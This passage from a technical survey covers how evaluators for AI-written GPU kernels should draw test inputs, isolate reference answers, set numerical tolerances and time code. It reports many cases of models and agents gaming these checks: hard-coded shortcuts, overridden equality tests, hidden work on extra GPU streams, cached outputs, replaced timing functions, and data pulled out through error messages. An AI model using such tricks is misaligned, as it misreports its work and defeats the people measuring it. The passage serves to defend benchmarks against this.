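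This is probably because each test input is an entire array. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If a kernel mishandles one random value in a million, nearly every such matrix contains several of these values, and comparing all entries will reveal the error if it exceeds the tolerance. For most faulty kernels, $p$ is therefore close to 1, and the first draw exposes them. More draws help with errors that depend on the input as a whole, such as one in a branch that runs only when the two largest entries are equal.

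Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of inputs has just under a 1% chance of passing 90 tests, but submitting it 100 times, with a new seed each time, raises the chance of at least one pass to 63%. The evaluator should limit the number of final attempts or draw more test inputs as that number grows.

### Fresh values from a narrow range

The fraction $p$ depends on the generator. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged, is correct on every array of numbers between 0 and 1. If the generator draws only such arrays, $p$ is 0, and the formula gives the kernel a 100% chance of passing however many draws the evaluator makes. If the generator draws numbers between −1 and 0 instead, $p$ is 1.

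*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two more examples from KernelBench. One task subtracts 2 from its input and applies ReLU, so the answer is always zero when the inputs are between 0 and 1. A wider range of inputs fixes this. The other task averages the output of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one. That average depends only on the length of the list, so changing the input values won't help and the task itself has to change. Using additional tests written by OpenAI's o3-mini and checked by hand, the study found that KernelBench had overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

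Newer evaluators include unusual values. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tests each kernel on normally distributed numbers and then on a version in which about one value in a thousand is 50 times as large. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that optimises kernels by repeated trial, chooses values to suit the operation, such as rows of large identical numbers for a softmax or almost constant data for a normalization. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) draws from ten families of inputs, including sparse arrays, ties and numbers that nearly cancel. It found two incorrect kernels among 100 that had passed KernelBench's own tests. It also perturbs the timing of GPU threads and attempts formal proofs, so the inputs alone may not explain this result.

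An evaluator with several families should run all of them instead of picking at random. Suppose there are ten families and only one exposes a certain error, but does so every time. Ten tests, one per family, are certain to find the error. If the evaluator picks a family at random for each test, $p$ is 0.1, and it needs 44 tests to have a 99% chance of finding the error.

### KernelBench-Verified

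The most detailed study of what such tests change is Zhang and colleagues' KernelBench-Verified. They took the 250 KernelBench tasks, had seven frontier models write five kernels for each, and scored the fastest correct one. Three tasks dropped out of the scoring because their answer is always zero. The hidden tests use the standard inputs and three variants of them:

- The inputs multiplied by 3 expose overflow and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers.
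- The inputs multiplied by 0.01 expose trouble near zero, such as division by a very small variance.
- The inputs multiplied by −1 expose kernels that are only correct for positive numbers.

Zhang and colleagues required a kernel to pass all four versions but timed it only on the standard inputs. Separately, they turned on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline. They counted a task as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one, and as affected by the baseline change if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more.

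| Tasks | Hidden tests only | TF32 baseline only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 26 | 16 | 0 | 58 |
| Chains of operations (100) | 2 | 32 | 5 | 61 |
| Whole networks (50) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 43 |
| All (250) | 29 (11.6%) | 53 (21.2%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

The 11.6% counts every task on which at least one of the seven models failed, and some of the failures were honest mistakes, so it is not a rate of cheating. In one case, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the difference of two averages, a textbook formula that loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 on the inputs multiplied by 3. The negated inputs exposed the most failures, mainly in kernels that relied on positive numbers.

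With both changes, no model averaged more than 1× at any of the three difficulty levels. GPT-5.5's overall average fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, though it still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered its average to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90×.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix units by default. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on chains of operations, against 0.85× before. They take this as confirmation that the fall came from the old baseline rather than from a general inability of the models. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because matrix multiplication also takes less time in BF16, so a kernel that reduces memory traffic by merging operations saves a larger share of the total time.

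The hidden tests did not catch everything. Zhang and colleagues took the 453 kernels that passed all four versions and still beat the TF32 baseline, and had two language models look for cheating in the source code. Both models flagged the same six. On manual review two of these turned out to be legitimate, since they only hard-coded a dimension that the task fixes. Zhang and colleagues classed the other four as genuine hacks:

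- A kernel for a loss function paired the predictions with the wrong targets. The final answer is an average over a billion random entries, and it comes out almost the same either way.
- A kernel for running products stopped as soon as the product had become too small to represent and turned into zero.
- A kernel replaced the computed length of a vector with a constant, which is right unless one part of the vector happens to be zero.
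- A kernel started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers. After 512 steps the difference was smaller than the tolerance.

The running product is a doubtful case. Once a product reaches zero, it stays there whatever finite numbers follow, so the kernel's answers are correct for all ordinary inputs. But its speed depends on the test inputs, because numbers between 0 and 1 bring the product to zero early. Testing with the inputs multiplied by 3 might have revealed this, but the evaluator had dropped them for this task because the reference produced invalid values on them. The evaluator also times kernels only on the standard inputs, so it wouldn't have detected a slower run anyway.

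The count of four is also probably too low. One of the two language models flagged eight more kernels with incorrect algebra whose outputs stayed within the tolerance on all four versions. Zhang and colleagues did not count these as hacks because the other model had not flagged them.

For the four hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels used the old shortcut. Four cases is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a model that does not know the test inputs cannot tailor its code to them. The four variants are now public and fixed, so future models could anticipate them. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify its assumptions and write inputs that break them.

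### Should the shapes vary too?

Zhang and colleagues changed the values of the inputs but kept their shapes (the dimensions of the arrays), mainly because kernels legitimately depend on shapes. If a programmer knows that a loop will run exactly 64 times, the compiler can unroll it and keep the intermediate results in registers, the GPU's fastest storage. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly for this reason. A test with other shapes would penalise the kind of specialisation that makes handwritten kernels worthwhile.

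Testing with new shapes would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, because that kernel ran a correct implementation on inputs of any shape but the original. The evaluator could expose the shortcut only by testing new values in the original shape.

The argument for testing several sizes is that kernels often break at awkward ones. A GPU divides an array into tiles, and a kernel may mishandle the remainder when the tiles do not fit exactly. *AutoKernel* therefore runs each kernel on 8 to 10 configurations and adds dimensions such as 1,023 and 4,097. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* criticises KernelBench for not varying the input shapes or testing arrays whose entries are not contiguous in memory, and includes an incorrect kernel that KernelBench had passed.

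Whether the evaluator should announce the input shapes or draw them at random depends on where the kernel will be used. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also assume fixed shapes, because engineers tune machine-learning kernels, and often recompile them, for the sizes they will run on. In that case the shape is part of the task and the evaluator should announce it. A kernel for a general library has to handle many shapes, so its evaluator should draw them at random along with the values. The word position in Chun's contest was a single number, like a dimension, but it changes with every word a model processes, so a kernel that hard-codes it is useless outside the test.

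### What the feedback gives away

A hidden input can also leak through the evaluator's replies. A pass or fail carries at most one bit. A score between 0 and 1 with four decimal places can carry about 13 bits, so five such scores could in principle reveal a 64-bit seed. Error messages can carry far more than a score.

Peng and colleagues audited their own runs for leaks. Their agents could submit programs repeatedly and saw unrounded scores, and in the 90 runs on packing and scheduling they also saw full error messages. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed where the evaluator was stored on the machine, though no program used this information. In two runs, the agents deliberately used error messages to send back values their programs had computed, but these didn't include any hidden inputs. Agents also made three attempts to reconstruct the hidden inputs from the scores, by working backwards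 or trying out seeds, and all failed. One agent believed it had found the right seed, but only 1.1% of its values matched, about what guessing among the 81 possible values would give.

An earlier run went worse, on a task where the agents were supposed to find an equation from their scores without seeing the data. An error message revealed the evaluator's location, and later programs found the data file, fitted the equation to it and returned the results in error messages. The answer then spread to the two other agents in the same search. Peng and colleagues discarded all the runs of that configuration and repeated them with less feedback. A failed program now returns only the type and line of the error, plus a short message if the evaluator itself rejected the program. The evaluator also refuses to load programs that import anything except two mathematics modules, or that call functions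 for opening files or executing other code. In the repeated runs, agents again tried to get values out in 14 submissions, but none succeeded. The programs still ran as ordinary processes with no sandbox, so one that got past the loading check might have reached files on the machine.

An evaluator that reports only a speed score can still leak the sizes of its hidden test inputs. Budanaz and colleagues found an agent that submitted programs whose running time depended on those sizes, so it could work them out from the reported speedup. The agent gained nothing because the final grade used a separate secret seed, and its final answer scored about 1×.

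Separate seeds for practice and final scoring work because knowing the specific practice inputs doesn't help an author with the final ones. But both sets come from the same generator, so knowledge of its patterns carries over. The practice feedback should therefore not describe the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a model is told which of the four variants its kernel failed, it could patch the kernel for that variant without fixing the underlying error.

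Withholding practice scores altogether would be safer, but it leads to worse code. In Budanaz and colleagues' experiments, programs from agents with no scores and one submission ran at 0.88 times the speed of programs from agents with unlimited scores and submissions. Limiting only the final submissions seems to make little difference to performance. For the two models they compared, agents with unlimited practice and one final submission did about as well as agents with unlimited submissions.

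## How should it obtain the right answers and compare outputs with them?

An evaluator that draws new inputs for every run has to compute the answers with its own reference, since it can't look them up. It shouldn't accept an expected value, a checksum or an error estimate from the candidate, because a candidate that returns a wrong answer can also return a checksum that matches it.

The reference should also be out of the candidate's reach. *Kevin* (2025) describes an early project that used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels. The project's smaller models often copied the reference, inherited its methods, or called it inside error-handling code. These submissions were probably the only ones to earn any reward on hard tasks, so training reinforced them. Copying the reference gains nothing when speed is scored, but inheriting from it is more worrying because it only works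 if the reference is loaded in the candidate's process, where the candidate may also be able to change it.

### A safe order of operations

1. The evaluator copies the inputs, gives the candidate one copy and keeps the other where the candidate can't write to it.
2. It runs the candidate and waits for the GPU to finish.
3. It copies the output into its own memory, so that nothing the candidate does later can alter it.
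4. It runs the reference on the private inputs, in a process that has never loaded the candidate's code.
5. It compares the two outputs in that same process.

If the evaluator runs the candidate before the reference, the answer doesn't exist yet while the candidate is running. Many evaluators run the reference first. *SOL-ExecBench* prepares the reference outputs separately, then sends them to the worker process that runs the candidate. The comparison then happens where the candidate's output already is, but the candidate shares that process with the answers. METR's o3 kernel got its answer from such a process. Sending the candidate's output to a separate process that holds the answers is safer, although copying a large array between processes takes time. KernelQuest, a kernel benchmark from the company Turing, runs the reference and the candidate in separate subprocesses and checks that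 the output occupies fresh storage.

### The answer left in memory

A kernel that does nothing can pass if the reference runs first. Suppose the evaluator copies the reference's output elsewhere and releases the original array. The candidate then allocates an output array of the same size without clearing it, and PyTorch reuses the same block of memory, which still holds the right answer. The candidate returns the array without writing to it, and the comparison finds no error.

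METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports a probable early case, in which METR removed one result that was far too fast and attributed it to this kind of reuse. The reuse can be accidental, since a kernel with a bug that skips part of its output can pass if the skipped part still holds the old numbers.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* prevents this reuse by keeping the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over. This takes about 4.3 gigabytes for a 32,768 × 32,768 array of 32-bit numbers, and it protects only the final output. If a task ends with a ReLU and all the values reaching it are positive, the reference's previous intermediate result equals the answer, and PyTorch may already have released that result's memory.

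An evaluator can close that gap by overwriting released memory with invalid values before the candidate starts, so any entry the candidate skips fails the comparison. Running the reference afterwards, in another process, avoids the problem altogether. Outputs from earlier tests may still be in memory, but they are wrong for the new inputs.

### When the reference is also the baseline

If the reference's running time is also the baseline, a candidate can benefit in a second way from interfering with the reference. Making the reference take twice as long doubles the candidate's speedup, just as halving the candidate's own time would.

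A candidate that shares a process with the evaluator can easily change global numerical settings that affect both the baseline's speed and the reference answers. Turning TF32 off for the whole process could slow a TF32 baseline several times over. If the candidate turns TF32 on and the evaluator then runs a reference meant to run in full precision, the reference will have the same rounding errors as the candidate, and the comparison can't detect them.

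The evaluator in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* restores the settings before it times the reference and rejects candidates that change prohibited ones. Both measures protect only the settings that the evaluator's author listed. Timing the reference in a process that never loads the candidate protects every setting, provided the evaluator first ends the candidate's process so that leftover work doesn't slow the GPU.

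*SOL-ExecBench* defines the right answer with a reference written for readability and takes its baseline time from a separate, faster implementation. The evaluator reports only the candidate's time in milliseconds, and the benchmark later computes the score using the baseline for that release. Because the baseline isn't run during the evaluation, the candidate can't interfere with it, but the comparison is fair only if both times come from the same kind of GPU under the same conditions.

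### Checks that need no tolerance

The evaluator should check what kind of object it has received before it compares any numbers. In Python, an object can define its own equality test, and one of the o3 submissions that METR caught used this to make every comparison succeed. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system that trains a model to speed up GPU code, therefore requires an ordinary PyTorch array on the right device, with memory allocated to it. An evaluator that accepts only raw bytes and interprets them itself avoids this problem.

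The output must also match the right answer in shape and number type. Some comparison routines stretch a small array to fit a larger one, so a single number could pass for a whole matrix of equal values. *SOL-ExecBench* checks both shape and type, and rejects an output of all zeros when the right answer is nontrivial.

Every ordinary comparison with NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero, for example) is false, so an evaluator that fails a candidate when the error is greater than the tolerance will accept NaN. One that passes a candidate only when the error is at most the tolerance will reject it. Where the reference returns NaN or infinity, the candidate should return the same value in the same position.

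Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested that last requirement on 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had already accepted. They scattered NaNs and infinities through the inputs, and 868 kernels failed, most often by returning an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity. In total, 39.5% of the kernels failed at least one check that involves no tolerance, or 8.7% if the NaN and infinity test is excluded.

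Whether those 868 kernels are wrong depends on the task. A user whose data never contains NaN won't notice the difference, and Zhang and colleagues treat similar cases in their audit as arguable rather than as cheating. But NaN is often the first sign that a neural network's training has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides it can silently corrupt the results. The task description should state how a kernel must handle NaN.

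### Absolute and relative tolerance

For the remaining entries, evaluators usually apply the same test as KernelBench, $|c - r| \le \alpha + \rho\,|r|$, where $c$ is the candidate's value, $r$ is the reference value, $\alpha$ is the absolute tolerance and $\rho$ is the relative tolerance. If both tolerances are 0.0001 and the reference value is 80, the candidate may be off by 0.0081, nearly all of it from the relative part. For a reference value of 0.002, it may be off by about 0.0001, which is 5% of the value. For a reference value of 0.00005, an output of zero passes.

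The tolerance needs an absolute part because a purely relative tolerance would shrink almost to nothing near zero, but the absolute part makes the test useless for tasks whose outputs are all tiny. METR compared outputs with an absolute tolerance of 0.01 and removed the tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. This filter and others for outputs that hardly varied removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired many such tasks, for instance by removing multiplications that had pushed the output towards zero.

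The tolerance should scale with the reference's value, as in the formula, and not with the candidate's. This is easy to get wrong because PyTorch's comparison function scales the tolerance by whichever array comes second. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) puts the candidate second. For a reference value of 80, this raises the upper limit only from 80.81 to 80.82 when both tolerances are 0.01, but from 120.5 to 161 when both are 0.5. In a handwritten version of the formula that scales by the candidate, an infinite output would make the tolerance infinite and pass.

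### Too loose

A loose tolerance lets a candidate gain speed by using lower precision. Rounding a number to BF16, which keeps 8 significant bits, changes it by up to 0.4%. For FP16, with 11 bits, the limit is 0.05%, and for ordinary 32-bit numbers it is about 0.000006%. If a 32-bit task has a tolerance of 1%, a candidate can often pass while doing much of its work in 16 bits, which halves the data it has to move. This was the most common trick among the submissions that *SOL-ExecBench* rejected.

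Evaluators disagree about whether lower-precision arithmetic should count as cheating. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* forbids it. *SOL-ExecBench* permits it when the inputs and outputs have the required types and the result meets a tight tolerance. The second policy fits an evaluator that checks only outputs and time, because enforcing a ban requires somebody to inspect the code. If users would object to the less precise result, the tolerance is too loose.

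Loose tolerances can also let plainly wrong answers through. *CUDA-L1* found candidates that returned a stored output from an earlier input, which in a few cases was close enough to the new answer to pass. Human programmers have the same problem with their own tests. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, describes a bug in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, that corrupted some outputs by reading from the wrong place in memory. The test allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5 in most cases and left out some of the conditions that triggered the bug.

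Shi examined the test histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that programmers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. This is probably because people get annoyed right away when a test rejects correct code but don't notice when it accepts faulty code.

Even at a standard tolerance, passing a test is a poor guide to how a kernel will affect a complete model. Wang and colleagues took published kernels that had passed at KernelBench's usual tolerances (0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones) and put them into 13 real models. In 55% of 2,739 trials, at least one of the model's final answers changed. Accuracy usually changed little, staying within half a percentage point in 94.7% of trials, but in 11 trials it fell by more than 50 points. One language model, Gemma-4-E4B, dropped from 67.0% to 5.5% on a multiple-choice test. Of three kernels that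 had passed the same test for one operation in that model, one left the accuracy unchanged and the other two each lowered it by 59.5 points.

### Too tight

A tight tolerance, by contrast, can reject correct kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order can produce different results. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPU kernels split long sums among thousands of threads, so they nearly always add in a different order from the reference.

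Let $u$ be the largest relative error from a single rounding. For a sum of $n$ products $x_i y_i$, the worst-case error is about $n u \sum |x_i y_i|$. Roundings tend to cancel, however, and errors usually grow more like

$$\sqrt{n}\; u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i y_i|$$

With a million terms and 32-bit numbers, this is about 0.00006 times the sum of the magnitudes. A tolerance of 0.0001 leaves little room for a task with several such sums in a row. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's rate of correct answers on single operations fell from 99% to 83%, which they attributed to legitimate reordering. Its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×, because its kernels were slow on most of the tasks that dropped out.

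The formula also shows why no single relative tolerance suits all inputs. The error depends on the size of the terms, but the tolerance depends on the size of the result, which can be far smaller when positive and negative terms cancel. For example, FP16 numbers near 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so 999.9 rounds to 1,000. Then 1,000 − 999.9 comes out as 0 instead of 0.1, a relative error of 100% even though the rounding was correct.

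### Choosing the tolerance

For tasks in BF16 and 32-bit numbers, *SOL-ExecBench* sets each task's absolute tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, finding the tolerance required, and multiplying it by 1.25. If the runs required 0.004, the tolerance would be 0.005. Each test case also has its own relative tolerance and a matched ratio, which is the share of entries that have to agree. The matched ratio needs caution because, in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a ratio of 99% would leave about 168,000 entries free to take any value.

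Running only the reference may not show how much a correct kernel's output would differ if it added numbers in another order. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) instead sets tolerances by measuring correct kernels. For each operation and number type, Sarkar takes the largest error from each correct run, finds the 95th percentile of those errors, and multiplies it by 1.5. With these tolerances, the share of faulty cases detected rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but 20 of 1,882 correct cases failed that had passed before. For one attention kernel, the absolute tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023.

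These results are probably optimistic, because Sarkar did not test the tolerances on separate runs. Shi applied the same rule to later runs of kernels from three libraries, with PyTorch as the reference, and it rejected between 31% and 41% of the correct ones. This is partly because the tolerance that correct kernels need depends on the inputs. For one normalization kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs but 0.125 on rows of nearly degenerate data. An evaluator that draws from several families of inputs should therefore set a separate tolerance for each.

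Shi's own method derives the tolerance from the calculation. The evaluator's author specifies the mathematical operations and where a kernel may round, and a program calculates how far each entry could legitimately deviate on the given input. The method caught 116 of 124 kernels with planted faults, while fixed tolerances caught 59 to 83, and it rejected no correct kernel in the main tests. But checking the outputs typically took 83 times as long as running the kernel.

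When the candidate is untrusted, the evaluator must also decide where rounding is allowed, because a candidate that could declare its own precision could set its own tolerance. Shah and Shrestha judge each kernel by the precision it declares. That is reasonable in an audit of existing code, but in a competition a candidate could exploit it by declaring a lower precision to get a looser tolerance.

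*MKEvolve* (2026), a system of several AI agents that write kernels, compares intermediate results as well as the final one, because later steps can hide an earlier error. Each step has a tolerance based on 20 calibration runs. The candidate has to output its intermediate results for this to work, but fast kernels often save time by not storing them.

### When the reference is wrong

The design treats the reference as correct, so any error in it affects every verdict. One common error is low precision. Shi gives an example from the backward pass of a normalization, where a library kernel returned 0.00146484. A 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491, but the PyTorch reference, in BF16, gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerance rejected the correct kernel because its output differed too much from the reference's. The default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of that library's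 correct kernels, often for this reason.

The evaluator should compute the answers at higher precision than the candidate uses. Shah and Shrestha round the inputs to 16 bits once, so the reference and the candidate start from the same numbers, and run the reference in 32 bits. A precise reference may be slow, which is another reason to take the baseline from a different program.

Sometimes users want agreement with an existing program more than accuracy. Shi examined a change to a kernel library that added a rounding step to match a popular implementation. The old kernel was more accurate, so it passed a test against the exact mathematics but failed one against that implementation. The evaluator's author has to choose whether the exact mathematics or the existing implementation defines the task.

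A reference can also return different outputs for the same input. Some recurrent networks in KernelBench kept their internal state between calls, so the right output depended on how many times the evaluator had run them. METR and the Stanford lab both changed these tasks to make the state an explicit input. An evaluator's author can detect this fault by running the reference twice on the same input, and can detect outputs that never change by running it on different inputs.

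### Tasks with several valid answers

Comparing outputs with a single reference works only if the task has one right answer, apart from rounding. A route-finding task may have two shortest routes, and a candidate that returns the one that isn't the reference fails despite being correct. *EvilGenie* draws 154 hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, and found that its evaluator accepts only one answer to some problems that have several. Other problems had test cases that violated the problem description. If the score is used for training, these errors are worse than noise, because a correct program fails and one written to match the faulty expected values passes.

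Sometimes the evaluator can remove the ambiguity, either by adding a rule to the task (such as "return the alphabetically first route") or by putting both outputs into a standard form before comparing them. Otherwise it needs a *checker*, a trusted program that reads the input and the candidate's output and decides whether the output is valid. For the route, the checker confirms that each road exists and that the route connects the right places. It then adds up the length itself, ignoring any total the candidate reports, and compares it with the length of the reference's route. For some tasks, including matrix multiplication, checking an answer can take much less computation than recomputing it.

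A checker has to test every condition that a valid answer must meet. For example, a sorting checker that only confirms the numbers are in order will accept a list of zeros, so it must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Random outputs are harder to check because two correct programs will draw different samples from the same distribution. *SOL-ExecBench* has special evaluators for sampling tasks. One general solution is to supply the random numbers as input and specify how the program must use them, so that there is only one correct answer. If the candidate has to generate its own random numbers, the evaluator can only compare many samples with the expected distribution, and some correct candidates will fail by chance.

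## How can it measure running time reliably?

When speed counts, the evaluator also has to time the candidate, and each time has to belong to an output that it checked. A single timed call works like this:

1. The evaluator places a new input in GPU memory and waits until the GPU has finished all earlier work.
2. It starts the clock and calls the candidate.
3. When the call returns, it waits until all of the candidate's work has finished.
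4. It stops the clock.
5. It copies the output and compares the copy with the reference's answer for that input.

The wait in step 1 keeps leftover work out of the measurement. *Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026), which times neural networks on an H100, synchronizes immediately before the start marker. According to the paper, using only the main processor's clock can make the measured time too long or too short, depending on how full the GPU's queue is. Step 3 is harder because the candidate may have started work that the evaluator doesn't know about.

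### Work outside the measured interval

This timeline shows a kernel that takes 3 milliseconds, timed correctly and then in three faulty ways. S and E mark the start and end of the measured interval, the equals signs show when the kernel is running, and c is the comparison.

```
ms                0         1         2         3         4
Correct timing    S=============================E ccc
Stop at launch    SE============================  ccc
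Second stream     SE                              ccc
  (other stream)   =============================
Delayed work      SEc=============================ccc
```

The faulty evaluators stop the clock when the work is launched, before it finishes, time the wrong stream, or accept an object whose contents the candidate's code computes only when its output is checked. In each case the output is correct, but the reported time is close to zero.

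KernelBench's early timer had the second-stream fault. It put both markers in the main stream and then waited for the whole GPU. That wait ensured that the output was complete before the comparison, but it came too late to affect the recorded time. In July 2025, *CUDA-L1* reported that when reinforcement learning rewarded a model according to this timer, 82 of the model's 250 programs started extra streams. The overall speedup appeared to be 18×, although the computation was no faster. Changing the prompt wasn't enough to stop this, so the developers changed the timer. It now makes the main stream wait for every stream the candidate has created before recording the end marker. With this and other repairs, the average speedup on the same GPU model was 3.12× and the median 1.42×.

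The repaired timer needs a complete list of the candidate's streams. *SOL-ExecBench* avoids the need for this list by forbidding extra streams. This also excludes some honest programs, which its developers accept because large language-model kernels usually gain little from running on several streams. An evaluator could also wait for all work on the GPU to finish before recording the end marker, which covers every stream without a list. This adds time, which *KernelFoundry* (2026) found to be significant for very fast kernels.

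The strictest rule is to copy the output before stopping the clock. Anything in the copy must have existed by then, whichever stream produced it, and work that finishes later can't affect the comparison. Copying also makes delayed work happen while the clock is running. However, the measured time then includes the copy. On an NVIDIA B200, whose memory can move 8 terabytes a second, copying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes at least 17 microseconds. This hardly matters for a kernel that runs for milliseconds, but it would nearly double the measured time of one that runs for 20 microseconds.

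### Why repeated timing invites caching

A single reading is too noisy to use, so evaluators repeat the call. A candidate can then reuse work from an earlier repetition, and this can happen even with honest code. Korolev (2026), in *What Irregularity Costs*, compared versions of a 3D-reconstruction program in three programming languages. One stage inserts blocks into a hash table. After one launch the blocks are already there, so timing a second launch on the same table would have measured only lookups, and Korolev gave every launch its own table to avoid this.

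The evaluator in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reused the same input addresses in every repetition, and an AI agent exploited this by caching outputs, much like the candidates in *SOL-ExecBench*. The developers responded by adding rules against such shortcuts to every agent's prompt. Caching would still improve an agent's score, so this fix relies on agents obeying the rules, and METR's experience with o3 suggests they may not.

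Twinkle, an AI agent, explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that new addresses alone don't solve the problem. The agent entered a 2026 competition run by GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. The task was to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large batches of matrices. One of its submissions took first place with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, against 7.1 for the runner-up.

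The evaluator checked the submission on a set of matrices, then timed it on the same matrices in the same process. The submission recognised their contents and returned its stored answers. The evaluator cleared the GPU's hardware cache between runs, but this doesn't erase what a program keeps in ordinary memory. The evaluator also checked the output of every timed run, and all were correct. So binding and completion held, but freshness failed. The agent's best program without stored answers took 29.9 milliseconds. The cached submission no longer appears in the ranking.

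Twinkle concludes that every timed call needs an input the candidate has never seen, including in earlier timed calls. Drawing one secret seed for the whole session isn't enough, because the candidate can store its answer from the first timed call and return it in the others. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes an evaluator for one kernel task that refills the inputs before each of twenty timed calls and checks every output. This closed a caching exploit in an earlier version.

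Whether caching is cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A service that often receives the same matrix should cache the answer. Twinkle suggests that a competition that allows caching should publish two running times, one for new inputs and one for inputs the program has already solved.

Checking every timed output can be expensive when the reference is slow. The evaluator could instead save all the outputs and check a random selection. Suppose it times 50 calls on new inputs and then checks five. A candidate that skips the work in 25 of the calls halves its total time, but it escapes only if all five checks fall on the other 25:

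$$\binom{25}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5} \approx 2.5\%$$

If the evaluator times 50 calls and checks five of the outputs at random, a candidate that skips one call goes undetected 90% of the time but reduces its measured time by only 2%. The evaluator has to choose the five after collecting all the outputs, since otherwise the candidate might learn which calls will be checked.

### The protocol of SOL-ExecBench

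*SOL-ExecBench* combines many of these defences. For each input shape, it runs three trials, each with 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and reports the mean over the trials. Before every timed run, it makes fresh copies of the inputs at addresses shifted by 256 bytes and fills a 256 MB buffer with zeros to push old data out of the GPU's cache. It runs one job at a time on each GPU and locks the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz.

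| Step | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| 10 warm-up runs | None; it reduces noise |
| 50 timed runs in each of 3 trials | None; it reduces noise |
| Fresh copies of inputs at shifted addresses | Freshness, in part |
| 256 MB cache clear | Freshness, in part |
| Locked clock, one job per GPU | None; it makes times comparable |
| No extra streams, a count of running threads, only ordinary arrays as outputs | Completion |
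| Check that nobody has replaced the timing functions | Isolation |
| Separate correctness trials on several random inputs | Adequacy, in part |

The copies contain the same values as the originals, so a candidate that recognises inputs by their values, as the eigenvalue submission did, could still return a stored answer. To catch this, *SOL-ExecBench* has a language model read the candidate's source code before the evaluation.

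No step in the table provides binding, because the comparison with the reference happens in separate trials. For example, one submission used a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. The recording pass computed the right answer and put it in the output array, but a mix-up between streams left the recording empty. The submission passed the correctness check even though its timed replays did no work. Giving each timed run new values and checking its output would have exposed both this submission and any that stored its answers.

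Attacks on timing were common. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams and 67 returned stored outputs. Timer manipulation also occurred in KernelBot, a series of open kernel competitions with public evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a filter for these competitions that combines fixed rules, physical speed limits and a language-model judge. After they introduced it, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37%, although these counts include only recognised hacks. If the evaluator keeps its clock in another process, the candidate can't replace the timing functions.

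### Fifteen calls in one launch

An accurate clock isn't always enough, as a case that came to light in March 2026 shows. In a GPU MODE competition on multiplying groups of matrices in a 4-bit number format, the evaluator timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. An AI agent's submission did the work of all 15 calls in a single kernel launch.

| Matrix groups and size ($N$, $K$) | One normal call (µs) | One launch for all 15 (µs) | Reported time per call (µs) | Apparent speedup |
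|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 groups, 7,168 and 2,048 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70× |
| 2 groups, 3,072 and 4,096 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52× |
| 2 groups, 4,096 and 1,536 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88× |

The merged launch was faster because it incurred a fixed startup time only once, while 15 separate calls incur it 15 times. The kernel took about 19.5 microseconds even when it had almost nothing to compute. In the first row, 15 normal calls would take 588 microseconds, and merging them saved 242. The 14 startups avoided would take about 273 microseconds, which is enough to account for the whole saving.

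For the competition's fourth case, which had larger matrices, the submission switched to ordinary calls. When analysts forced it to merge the calls there too, the merged launch took 770.43 microseconds, or 51.4 per call, against 55.5 for a normal call. The computation took so long that the startup time hardly mattered.

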